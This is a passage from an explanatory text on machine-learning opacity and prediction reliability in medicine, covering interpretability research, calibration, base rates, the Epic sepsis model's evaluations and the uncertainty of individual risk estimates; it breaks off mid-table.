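A layer with two units can hold three concepts by storing each as a pair of values, such as (1, 0) for the first, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third. To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the stored values by that concept's own pair and adds up the results. If only the first concept is present, the checks give 1 for the first and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative results to zero then leaves only the first concept. If the second and third concepts occur together, the stored values add up to (−1, 0), and the checks for those two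 concepts give only 0.5 each. The method works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of concepts in a large body of text. But inspecting one unit at a time does not reliably identify a concept, because a value of −0.5 in the first unit fits the second and third equally well.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes the resulting problem, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls *representational opacity*. In most scientific models, each variable stands for something, such as a temperature or a population. In a deep network, each concept involves many units and each unit is involved in many concepts. Working out what the units refer to takes further inferences that often nobody knows how to make. For example, psychiatrists who analyze brain scans may choose to measure the thickness of the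 cortex because it matters in their field. A network that constructs its own measurements from the pixels may produce quantities with no clear meaning for a psychiatrist. Humphreys thinks people may never be able to interpret some of these.

Ratti replies that this matters only for some goals. In cancer genomics, an opaque model is little use for explaining how a tumor develops, because researchers can't translate its parts into genes and processes. The same model can still sort tumors into molecular classes, which researchers can compare with clinical and laboratory measures. His reply is fair where such a comparison is available, but the clinician at Bed 4 has to decide before any outcome can confirm the score.

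### How much there is to read

A logistic regression for the 46 pneumonia features has 47 numbers, counting the constant. DenseNet-121, a network design that researchers often use for chest X-rays, has about 8 million. Language models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. Someone who read one weight per second nonstop would need about 93 days for the X-ray network and about 31,700 years for Kimi K2. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may also retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version.

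A model made of simple parts can still be too large to understand. A decision tree with a million branches consists entirely of if-then statements, but no one could keep it in mind. Epic's current model is closer to this case than to superposition, since it uses decision trees, which have no hidden units. The sum of many trees is hard to follow even if each tree is easy.

Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity *in practice*, where a person could understand the system given enough time and skill, from opacity *in principle*, where nobody can. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets have both kinds. They seem right about opacity in practice, but opacity in principle is harder to establish, because a better method might make it possible to interpret a layer that no one has interpreted so far.

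### Why training is hard to follow

Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that it is also difficult to understand how a model's weights came about, even though developers have complete access to the learning process. The code, settings and training data together describe exactly how every weight changes, but developers usually can't predict the result, even roughly, without running the training.

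Stein and Raidl give three reasons, the first of which is feedback. In the pneumonia example, each change to the asthma weight depended on the prediction error and then altered the next prediction. In a deep network, the update to one weight depends on the current values of weights throughout the network, which are also changing. Researchers have not found a manageable formula for the outcome of this process in networks of realistic size, so they run experiments and generalize from the results.

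Training is also sensitive to its starting point. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with an equation from population biology, in which each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.530, and a starting value of 0.52 leads to about 0.996. For neural networks, they cite an experiment in which the method of drawing the random starting weights changed the test error by up to 12 percent. In another experiment, a network learned the task with one method but failed to learn it with a slightly different one. Both experiments changed the method of drawing the starting weights, which is a bigger change than moving from 0.51 to 0.52. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that people may disagree about whether it counts as a small change.

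The third reason is that a model's behavior depends on its training data, including their order. In one experiment, a network learning to classify shapes started with easy ones such as squares and circles, and its later performance depended on when the researchers switched to harder shapes. In another, researchers altered a single training image in a way the eye can't detect, and the retrained network reversed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images. A hospital that retrains its model therefore can't tell by reading the new records how the model will change.

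Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how the models learn. They suspect that trying to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream" unless models are built to be interpretable from the start. That goes further than their argument supports. Researchers can still study a finished model whose training was unpredictable, and two networks with identical weights are equally readable however they were trained. In at least one case, researchers have read such a network almost completely.

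### Reading a network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 add up to 150, so the correct answer is 37. The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network only memorized these pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it also gave correct answers for pairs outside the training data.

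The researchers wanted to know what method it had learned. They found that the network had turned addition into rotation:

1. It places each number on a circle. In one version of the circle, each step from a number to the next is a turn of 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees.
2. It combines the positions of the two inputs with trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the position of their sum.
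3. For every possible answer, it calculates the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer lies at the same position as the sum, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

A single circle doesn't reliably separate the right answer, 37, from wrong ones. The wrong answer 45 is eight steps from 37, and eight turns of 44.6 degrees make almost a full circle, so its cosine is 0.998, close to 37's cosine of 1. The network therefore uses five circles with different step sizes. On the second, each step is 35/113 of a full circle, so 45 ends up nearly opposite 37, with a cosine of −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

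This account explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed the five step sizes from the computation, the network did no better than guessing. When they removed everything else, it did slightly better than it had originally. These results are strong evidence for the account, because an explanation that merely sounded right would be unlikely to pass such a test.

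Researchers still debate how to describe what these networks do. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) recounts a claim that networks with slightly different designs learn different methods, nicknamed "clocks" and "pizzas". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same, more abstract method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. These descriptions may all be correct at different levels of detail, so a model's output may not have a single explanation.

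The network is small but not trivial, with roughly 227,000 weights. Its task was unusually favorable for interpretation because the researchers knew the right answer for every input and could compare the weights with centuries of mathematics. For sepsis, by contrast, no one has a formula to look for inside a model.

### Reading language models

For larger models, researchers first need to undo superposition. They can do this with a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that learns to reproduce the values in one layer of the original model through a much larger set of units. During training, a penalty keeps almost all of these units at zero for any one input. In the example with three concepts on two units, the autoencoder would ideally have three units, one for each concept. Researchers then name each unit based on the texts that activate it. They call these units features, which here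 means patterns inside the model rather than items of input about a case.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that by mid-2024 the autoencoder method worked on models with billions of weights. It also lists failures in which some units never activate, others duplicate each other, or a broad concept splits into several narrow ones. Training the autoencoder again from a different random start can produce a different set of patterns, so the autoencoder shares the problem it was meant to solve, which Burrell had with the digit recognizer.

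A list of patterns doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed circuit tracing to find these connections. They replaced parts of each layer with a substitute built from sparse patterns, up to 30 million of them for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given text, they could then draw a graph in which each arrow shows how strongly one pattern contributed to another or to the output.

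One of their texts introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends after the "N" of its abbreviation. The model completes it with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate patterns for writing their first letter in the right position, and these lead to a pattern for writing "DAG". Other patterns represent being partway through an abbreviation that begins with "N". This account is derived from the model's computation, unlike an explanation that a language model writes about itself. Researchers can test the account by suppressing a pattern and checking how the output changes. Across their texts, the effects mostly agreed with the graphs.

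A single percentage doesn't fully show how much of the model's behavior this covers. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the version with substitute parts picked the same next word or word fragment as the original 50 percent of the time. The test left out the easiest predictions, so the share for ordinary text would probably be higher. To study one particular text, the researchers add corrections that force the outputs to match exactly, so the match doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. The full graph is too large to view, so they cut the number of patterns to about a tenth, which loses another 20 percent of the behavior explained. The reduced graph can still contain hundreds of patterns and tens of thousands of arrows.

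The method also leaves out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, a process called attention. The graph for "DAG" shows the word "National" having almost no effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through attention, where the method can't detect its effect. This could be a serious gap for decision support, because a graph of how a language model reached a diagnosis might show how it used a laboratory value from the patient's notes, but not why it used that value instead of another.

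Since then, the tools have become easier to use and have spread to other kinds of model. Anthropic released its software for anyone to try, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. *ADAG* (2026) automates some of the slowest work by grouping related parts of a graph and writing descriptions of them. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to image generators, where each graph accounts for one pattern at one position and one step of generating the image.

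These experiments used a network built for arithmetic, general language models or image generators, not decision support systems in use at hospitals, banks or courts. The pneumothorax classifier, whose visual patterns AI agents rated for signs of shortcuts, comes closer because it performs a medical task. Epic's sepsis model would be a poor candidate for these methods because it uses decision trees, which have no hidden layers to decompose. Neural networks for X-rays and language models that give medical advice are more promising.

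Developers may benefit before clinicians do. The uses that Barez and colleagues discuss include editing what a model has learned, steering its behavior and monitoring it, which are jobs for engineers with time to check their findings. They also warn that partial understanding can produce false confidence. Suppose an engineer labels a pattern "collapsed lung" after looking at the twenty X-rays that activate it most. If all twenty patients also have a chest drain, the pattern may be responding to the drain instead, and a doctor who sees the label beside the score would then trust the model for a bad reason.

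## What a probability output says and does not say

A hospital can check whether a model's scores are accurate without looking inside the model. It can take all the patients who received a score of 73 percent and count how many of them developed sepsis. Without this count, the hospital can't tell whether the score is a real probability or only ranks patients from lower to higher risk. Even a correct probability holds only for a particular group of patients, definition of sepsis and period of time.

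### From a raw score to a number between 0 and 1

Many models first calculate a raw score, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function from the pneumonia example then converts this score to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 1, for instance, becomes 0.73, which a screen could display as the 73 percent for the patient in Bed 4.

The sigmoid guarantees only that the output lies between 0 and 1. Doubling all the numbers that make up the raw score would raise the score from 1 to 2 and the output from 0.73 to 0.88. Halving them would lower the output to 0.62. All three versions rank patients in the same order, but at most one of these outputs can match the proportion of patients like this one who develop sepsis.

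Training usually moves a model's outputs toward the frequencies in the training data, which can differ greatly from those in a hospital. Because sepsis is rare, developers might train a model on equal numbers of patients with and without it. Of 100 training patients with an output of 0.73, 73 might have sepsis and 27 might not. In a hospital where 2 percent of patients have sepsis, patients without it outnumber those with it by 49 to 1. Among hospital patients with the same output, there would be 27 × 49 = 1,323 without sepsis for every 73 with it, so the actual risk would be 73/1,396, or about 5 percent. Developers can correct for this, but a clinician can't tell from the screen whether they did.

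Epic's score also ranks patients without giving their actual risk. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, call it "not an absolute probability", and it can differ greatly from a patient's actual risk. Dutta and colleagues found that at most half of the patients who reached the threshold had sepsis, no matter how high they set it.

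### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives,

P(outcome given stated p) = p.

If a model is well calibrated, 10 percent of the patients with a stated risk of 10 percent have the outcome, 73 percent of those with a stated risk of 73 percent have it, and so on. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, distinguish calibration from **discrimination**, which is how well a model separates people who have the outcome from people who don't. The AUC measures only discrimination.

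Here is an invented model that is good at one and bad at the other. It scores ten patients, two of whom develop sepsis.

| Patient | Score (%) | Score divided by 3.5 (%) | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 26 | Yes |
| 2 | 85 | 24 | No |
| 3 | 80 | 23 | Yes |
| 4 | 75 | 21 | No |
| 5 | 70 | 20 | No |
| 6 | 70 | 20 | No |
| 7 | 65 | 19 | No |
| 8 | 60 | 17 | No |
| 9 | 55 | 16 | No |
| 10 | 50 | 14 | No |

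Two patients with sepsis and eight without make 16 pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in every pair except patient 3 against patient 2, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94, which is excellent. But the scores average 70 percent, which would mean about seven cases of sepsis among the ten patients, and only two developed it.

Dividing every score by 3.5 lowers the average to 20 percent, which matches the observed rate. The AUC is still 0.94 because the order hasn't changed. The new scores may still be too low for the highest-ranked patients, since the top three add up to only 0.73 expected cases and two occurred among them. With ten patients, that could easily be chance. Collins and colleagues recommend plotting stated risks against observed outcomes because a model can be right on average while its risks are too high for some patients and too low for others.

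Conversely, a model that gave all ten patients a risk of 20 percent would be perfectly calibrated for this group but no help in deciding whom to examine first. Its AUC would be 0.5.

Some real systems rank well but are badly calibrated. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested an Epic score for the risk of opioid use disorder or overdose in three large health systems. Its AUC was 0.815, but it was poorly calibrated and predicted risks that were too low for the patients who had one of these outcomes. Epic's current sepsis model has a similar weakness. When Dutta and colleagues treated its scores as probabilities, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5 percentage points, which is large given that only 2.9 percent of the patients had sepsis.

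Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. A hospital can compare the scores with the outcomes of its own patients and work out a new conversion from score to probability, without changing the rest of the model. This requires enough local cases, and it won't distinguish between patients with the same score.

### Which group the number describes

Suppose the sepsis model is perfectly calibrated, so 73 of every 100 patients with a score of 73 percent develop sepsis. The clinician at Bed 4 can also see that her patient looks well. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients look ill and 48 of them develop sepsis, while the other 50 look well and 25 of them develop it. The risk is then 96 percent for patients who look ill and 50 percent for those who look well. The 73 percent figure is correct for the whole group, but 50 percent is more useful to the clinician because it takes her patient's appearance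 into account.

Philosophers and statisticians call this the **reference class problem**. Every patient belongs to many groups, and each group can have a different frequency of sepsis. A narrower group fits the patient better but contains fewer past cases, so its frequency is less certain. If the group is narrow enough, this patient is the only one in it. (Two models that are equally accurate overall can also give the same patient different risks, for reasons that have more to do with the models than with the groups.)

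Tuttle and colleagues examined Epic's sepsis alerts at three hospitals near Boston. Among all patients whose score reached 25, 14.5 percent had sepsis, but the share was 22.9 percent for patients under 34 and 13.7 percent for those over 69. The share was lower in the older group, even though sepsis was ten times as common there, because nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis also reached 25, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the younger ones. The figure for younger patients is based on only about 19 correct alerts, so it could be inaccurate.

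A probability also depends on the period it covers. The probability of sepsis within the next six hours is a different quantity from the probability of sepsis at some point during the hospital stay, and a score without a stated period could mean either.

### What a threshold assumes

Even a perfect probability does not tell the clinician what to do. She also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as unnecessary antibiotics and tests, and let M be the cost of a miss. If the patient has a probability p of sepsis, waiting has an expected cost of p × M and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is the better choice if p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

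p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the decision-maker should act when the probability is above 50 percent. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is 19 times as bad, to 5 percent.

If the patient in Bed 4 really had a 73 percent risk of sepsis, acting would be justified unless a false alarm were more than 2.7 times as bad as a miss, which few clinicians would believe. The clinician's dilemma therefore comes mostly from doubt about whether 73 percent is the right number for this patient. If the risk were actually 5 percent, as in the model trained on equal numbers, the decision would be much closer.

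M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If the clinician has already started antibiotics, even an accurate alert can prevent little of that harm. The formula also requires a calibrated probability, so a hospital that wanted to act above a 10 percent risk couldn't simply set Epic's threshold to 10.

The hospital, rather than the clinician, usually chooses the threshold. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that a lower threshold gives more timely alerts. It also produces more false alerts. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional case found, even if they never discuss it in those terms. The clinician who receives the alert does not see this judgment and may disagree with it.

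A common method for choosing an alert threshold includes an unstated judgment about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The method picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who don't. In a population of 100,000 patients where 2.9 percent have sepsis, one percentage point of sensitivity represents 29 patients and one percentage point of specificity represents 971. Weighting those points equally therefore treats a miss as about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for sepsis, but someone should have to justify it.

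Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity. At that threshold, the model would have caught 82 percent of sepsis cases and flagged 21 percent of all encounters. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best balance was at 18. They also calculated whether the model's benefits outweighed its false alarms for different values of F and M. The benefits outweighed the false alarms only at low threshold probabilities, meaning when false alarms do little harm compared with misses.

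### The 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model's original version on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
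|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Three measures come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is 843/2,552, or 33 percent.
- Specificity is 29,775/35,903, or 83 percent.
- Positive predictive value is 843/6,971, or 12 percent.

A clinician who receives an alert needs to know how often such alerts are correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that clinicians would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

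The alert did not change the probability of sepsis much. Before any alert, a patient's risk was 6.6 percent, the share of all hospitalizations that involved sepsis. An alert raised it to 12 percent, and the absence of an alert lowered it to 5.4 percent. By the cost formula, acting on every alert is better than ignoring them all only if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

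Many of the correct alerts were also of limited use. Only 183 of them were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so the model produced about 38 alerts for each such patient.

### Why the base rate matters

The share of patients who have a condition is its **base rate**. It has a large effect on positive predictive value, even if the model is equally good at detecting sepsis everywhere. Take 10,000 patients and keep the Michigan sensitivity of 33 percent and specificity of 83 percent:

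- At a base rate of 2 percent, 200 patients have sepsis and 66 of them trigger an alert. Of the 9,800 others, 17 percent, or 1,666, trigger one too. The positive predictive value is 66/1,732, or about 4 percent.
- At a base rate of 20 percent, 2,000 patients have sepsis and 660 of them trigger an alert, along with 1,360 of the 8,000 others. The positive predictive value is 660/2,020, or about 33 percent.

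With the same model and threshold, an alert could therefore be right 1 time in 26 on a general ward and 1 time in 3 in a unit full of very sick patients.

This calculation changes only the base rate, but in practice sensitivity and specificity tend to change too. In the Boston-area hospitals, the difference in specificity between older and younger patients was large enough to reverse the expected result. A hospital therefore can't work out how reliable its alerts will be by combining another hospital's sensitivity and specificity with its own base rate.

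### Evaluations since 2021

Epic has since replaced the original model, although Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organizations still used it in August 2025. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the original version on all 145,885 adult visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments in Houston. The last three evaluations in the table are of the current version.

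| Evaluation | Version | Threshold | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Original | 6 | 6.6% | 12% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | Original | 6 | 3.7% | 31% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Current, tuned to each system | 14 to 37 | 1.8% to 6.4% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Current, trained locally | 9 | 2.9% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Current, not tuned | 25 | 3.3% | 14.5% |

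The positive predictive value was more than twice as high in Houston as in Michigan, even though the model version and threshold were the same and the base rate was lower. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. In Michigan they excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. In Houston they counted an alert as correct if the patient had sepsis at any point in the stay, and in half of those cases the alert came after sepsis had begun. The median warning time was zero minutes. If one counts only sepsis that began within six hours after the alert, 550 of 7,183 alerts were correct, or less than 8 percent.

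In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the original version's positive predictive value was only 7 to 14 percent, so the newer one is clearly better. One of the four was the University of Michigan, so its results can be compared with those from 2021. Specificity was again 83 percent, while sensitivity rose from 33 to 60 percent. The positive predictive value rose only from 12 to 13 percent because the base rate in the new data was 4.1 percent. At the old base rate of 6.6 percent, the new model's alerts would have been right about 20 percent of the time.

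That base rate is lower partly because of how the researchers selected patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, and at Michigan these made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases. The hospital has no reliable score for these patients before sepsis begins.

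All the percentages in the table count each hospital stay once, but clinicians deal with one alert at a time. Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for every correct one when they counted by stay. When they checked the scores hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every correct one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Wong and colleagues likewise found that clinicians would need to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within 12 hours.

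Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUC further, to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that muting after early false alerts blocked later alerts that would have come closer to the start of sepsis. The effect depends on the muting rules, so other hospitals might get better results.

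A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results for the sepsis model from more than 900,000 patients and found a pooled AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The review's heterogeneity index was 99.7 percent, which means chance explains almost none of the variation between the results, so a hospital shouldn't expect to get 0.65 itself. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the review covered 22 studies of several Epic tools, and none had an average AUC above 0.79. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair objection for sepsis, given the newer version's results, but it doesn't apply to hospitals that still use the old version.

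### When the same score changes its meaning

Some of the variation comes from differences between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other coexisting illnesses were more common. This makes sense, because if most patients on a ward already have abnormal blood tests, those tests are less useful for identifying the ones with sepsis.

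Not every model varies this much. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960 for a different sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, at four sites. This is good evidence that a model can still rank patients well at new sites. It doesn't establish that a given score corresponds to the same risk at all four, because doubling every score at one site would leave its AUC unchanged.

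Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis, and what a score means also depends on which one is used. About 42,000 encounters reached a score of 9, and 11.4 percent of these involved sepsis under the broadest definition. Even if all 2,366 cases under the narrowest definition had reached that score, they would make up less than 6 percent of those encounters.

Different definitions of sepsis also explain part of the dispute between Epic and the researchers over the original model's accuracy. Singh says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way predicts when clinicians will recognize sepsis, which is less useful to them than a warning about cases they would otherwise miss. Wong and colleagues add that the original model used antibiotics as a feature, so it could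 raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

A score's meaning can also change over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. Within about three weeks, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained of too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis,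 which may not have suited patients with Covid-19.

Collins and colleagues argue that such variation is normal and that nobody can prove a model valid for all places and times. They object to calling a model "validated" because the word suggests lasting approval, when a study has only measured performance in one set of patients. A hospital would need to repeat the count on its own recent patients, and again after its patients, its laboratory routines or the model change.

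Using the model makes that count harder to interpret. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 requires a clinician to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Conversely, if early treatment stops an infection before it damages any organs, a useful alert will count as a false alarm.

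## Why one person's risk estimate is itself uncertain

A hospital can compare scores with outcomes to check whether the scores are right on average for groups of patients. But one patient's score could still have been quite different if the developers had trained the model on other patients or chosen another method.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A risk of 73 percent already expresses one kind of uncertainty. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, because the records leave out relevant information and perhaps because the illness is partly random. Statisticians call this **aleatoric uncertainty**. Adding a new laboratory test to the records might reduce it, but collecting more records of the same kind would not.

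**Epistemic uncertainty** is uncertainty about whether 73 percent is the right number. It exists because developers estimate risks from a limited set of past patients and make choices that other developers might make differently. The allergy model in *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* has both kinds of uncertainty. For one combination of blood results, it gives a 44 percent probability of allergic sensitization because some people with those results are sensitized and others are not. For another combination, the data contain only 36 people, so the estimate is unreliable whatever its value.

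Suppose 16 of 36 past patients had the outcome, which is 44 percent. A standard formula puts the plausible range for the true risk at 28 to 61 percent. If 1,600 of 3,600 patients had it, the range narrows to 43 to 46 percent. A screen would show "44%" in both cases, and the next patient's outcome would be about equally hard to predict.

Few tools show how uncertain their risk estimates are. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, a 2025 paper in the medical journal BMJ, Riley, Collins and colleagues compare two calculators for patients with brain injuries. CRASH estimates a hypothetical 54-year-old's risk of death or severe disability at 59 percent, with a range of 48 to 69 percent. IMPACT gives a single figure, without a range.

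### The bootstrap test

Developers could measure this uncertainty by collecting many new sets of patients and training a model on each. The **bootstrap** imitates this with the data they already have. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend the following steps:

1. Record the original model's estimate for every patient in the training data.
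2. Draw a new training set of the same size at random from those patients, putting each one back after the draw. Some patients then appear several times, and more than a third don't appear at all.
3. Build a new model from this set, repeating every step of the original method, including any automatic choice of features or settings.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of each original patient.
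5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.
6. Compare the estimates for each patient, for example by taking the range that contains the middle 95 percent of them.

In the pneumonia example, 5 of the 100 patients with asthma died, so a model with asthma as its only feature gives them a risk of 5 percent. Redrawing those 100 patients usually produces between 1 and 10 deaths, so models retrained on the redrawn data give the same patient a risk between 1 and 10 percent.

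The bootstrap can't detect an error that affects the whole dataset. The misleading asthma pattern would appear in nearly every redrawn set, so the retrained models would consistently predict lower risk for patients with asthma.

### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels at which a model can be stable or unstable, and illustrate them with a simulation in which they know everyone's true risk. Half of the simulated population has the outcome, and each model can use one feature that predicts it and ten that are noise. The researchers trained 1,000 models, each on a different random sample of 100 people, and applied them all to the same 100,000 people.

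| Level | What they compare across models | Result with 100 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean risk of the whole population | 42 to 58 percent for most models |
| Distribution | How the estimates spread between 0 and 100 percent | Noticeably different shapes, and often poor calibration |
| Subgroup | Mean risk of people with a low value of the real feature | Mostly 10 to 30 percent |
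| Individual | Risk of one person whose true risk is about 50 percent | 14 to 85 percent |

As the sample grows, the results in the upper rows of the table become stable sooner than those in the last row. By the researchers' earlier formulas, this example needs at least 385 training cases. That is enough to steady the average and the calibration curves, but individual estimates still varied a great deal. Even with 5,000 cases, estimates for a person with a true risk of 50 percent could be off by about 10 percentage points.

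Riley, Pate and colleagues repeated the exercise with real patients in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023). Their "multiverse" is the set of models the same developers could have built from other samples of the same size. The data covered 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 7 percent died within 30 days. They trained one model on all the patients and another on a random 500, then ran the bootstrap 500 times for each model.

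For a patient with an estimated risk of 20 percent, the retrained models gave estimates of 15 to 25 percent when they used the full data, but about 0 to 80 percent when they used 500 patients. The AUC did not reflect this difference. It was 0.82 for the 500-patient model and 0.80 for the full-data model, and it stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95 percent of the 500-patient model's retrained versions. Large errors for individuals can mostly cancel out in an overall measure like this.

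The range of 0 to 80 percent seems to include the most extreme of the retrained models. The BMJ paper uses the same data and sample size, and reports a 95 percent range of 8 to 58 percent for a patient with an estimated risk of 24 percent. That range is still too wide to help much in choosing a treatment.

Developers can plan for this uncertainty before they collect data. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) simulate thousands of possible models to estimate how many patients a study needs. Developers might, for example, aim for a 90 percent chance that a randomly chosen patient has less than a 5 percent risk of being placed on the wrong side of the treatment threshold.

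### Similar models, different estimates

The bootstrap repeats one method on different samples, so it does not show what another method would have produced. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (January 2026), Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues kept the patients the same and changed the type of model.

Their data covered 6,087 patients with leg symptoms that suggested deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can be fatal if it travels to the lungs. Ultrasound showed a clot in 1,146 of them, or 19 percent. All the models used the same six features: age, sex, a blood test called D-dimer, previous thrombosis, active cancer, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. The researchers trained five types of model and applied a threshold of 2 percent, which is low because missing a clot is dangerous. The last column gives the estimates for patient 195,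 one of ten selected at random.

| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patient 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 98% | 31% | 1.1% |
| Ridge regression (logistic regression with weights pulled toward zero) | 0.84 | 100% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 82% | 75% | 1.2% |
| Support vector machine (seeks the widest gap between the two groups) | 0.82 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
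| Random forest | 0.81 | 81% | 81% | 0% |

Two of the five models put patient 195 above the threshold and three put the patient below. The random forest's estimate is the share of its 1,000 trees that predict thrombosis. Practically none did for this patient, so the estimate was 0 percent, but that doesn't mean a clot is impossible.

The three models with an AUC of 0.84 would also lead to very different workloads. Ridge regression flags every patient, logistic regression flags about three quarters, and the neural network flags about 36 percent. The network flags fewer patients but misses roughly 200 of the 1,146 clots.

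Some of this disagreement is due to miscalibration. The random forest tended to overestimate risks and the support vector machine to underestimate them, and recalibration could correct part of that. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe the neural network as well calibrated, but by their figures, about 5 percent of the patients with a predicted risk below 2 percent had a clot, so it underestimated risk in the range that matters for this decision.

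Other differences had no effect on treatment. Logistic regression put patient 1142's risk at 36 percent, the neural network at 37 percent and the random forest at 3 percent, but all five models placed this patient above the threshold. The researchers tested the models on the same patients they had trained them on, so the AUCs may be somewhat too high. Still, they give sensible advice, which is to calibrate the models first and then treat agreement between them as a reason for more confidence in an estimate.

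In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much each source of epistemic uncertainty contributes, using models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. They tested every combination of 33 modeling methods, 6 ways of measuring features or filling gaps in the records, and training data from 3 hospitals, 594 in all. For each combination, they trained a model on each of 100 random samples, then applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

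| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
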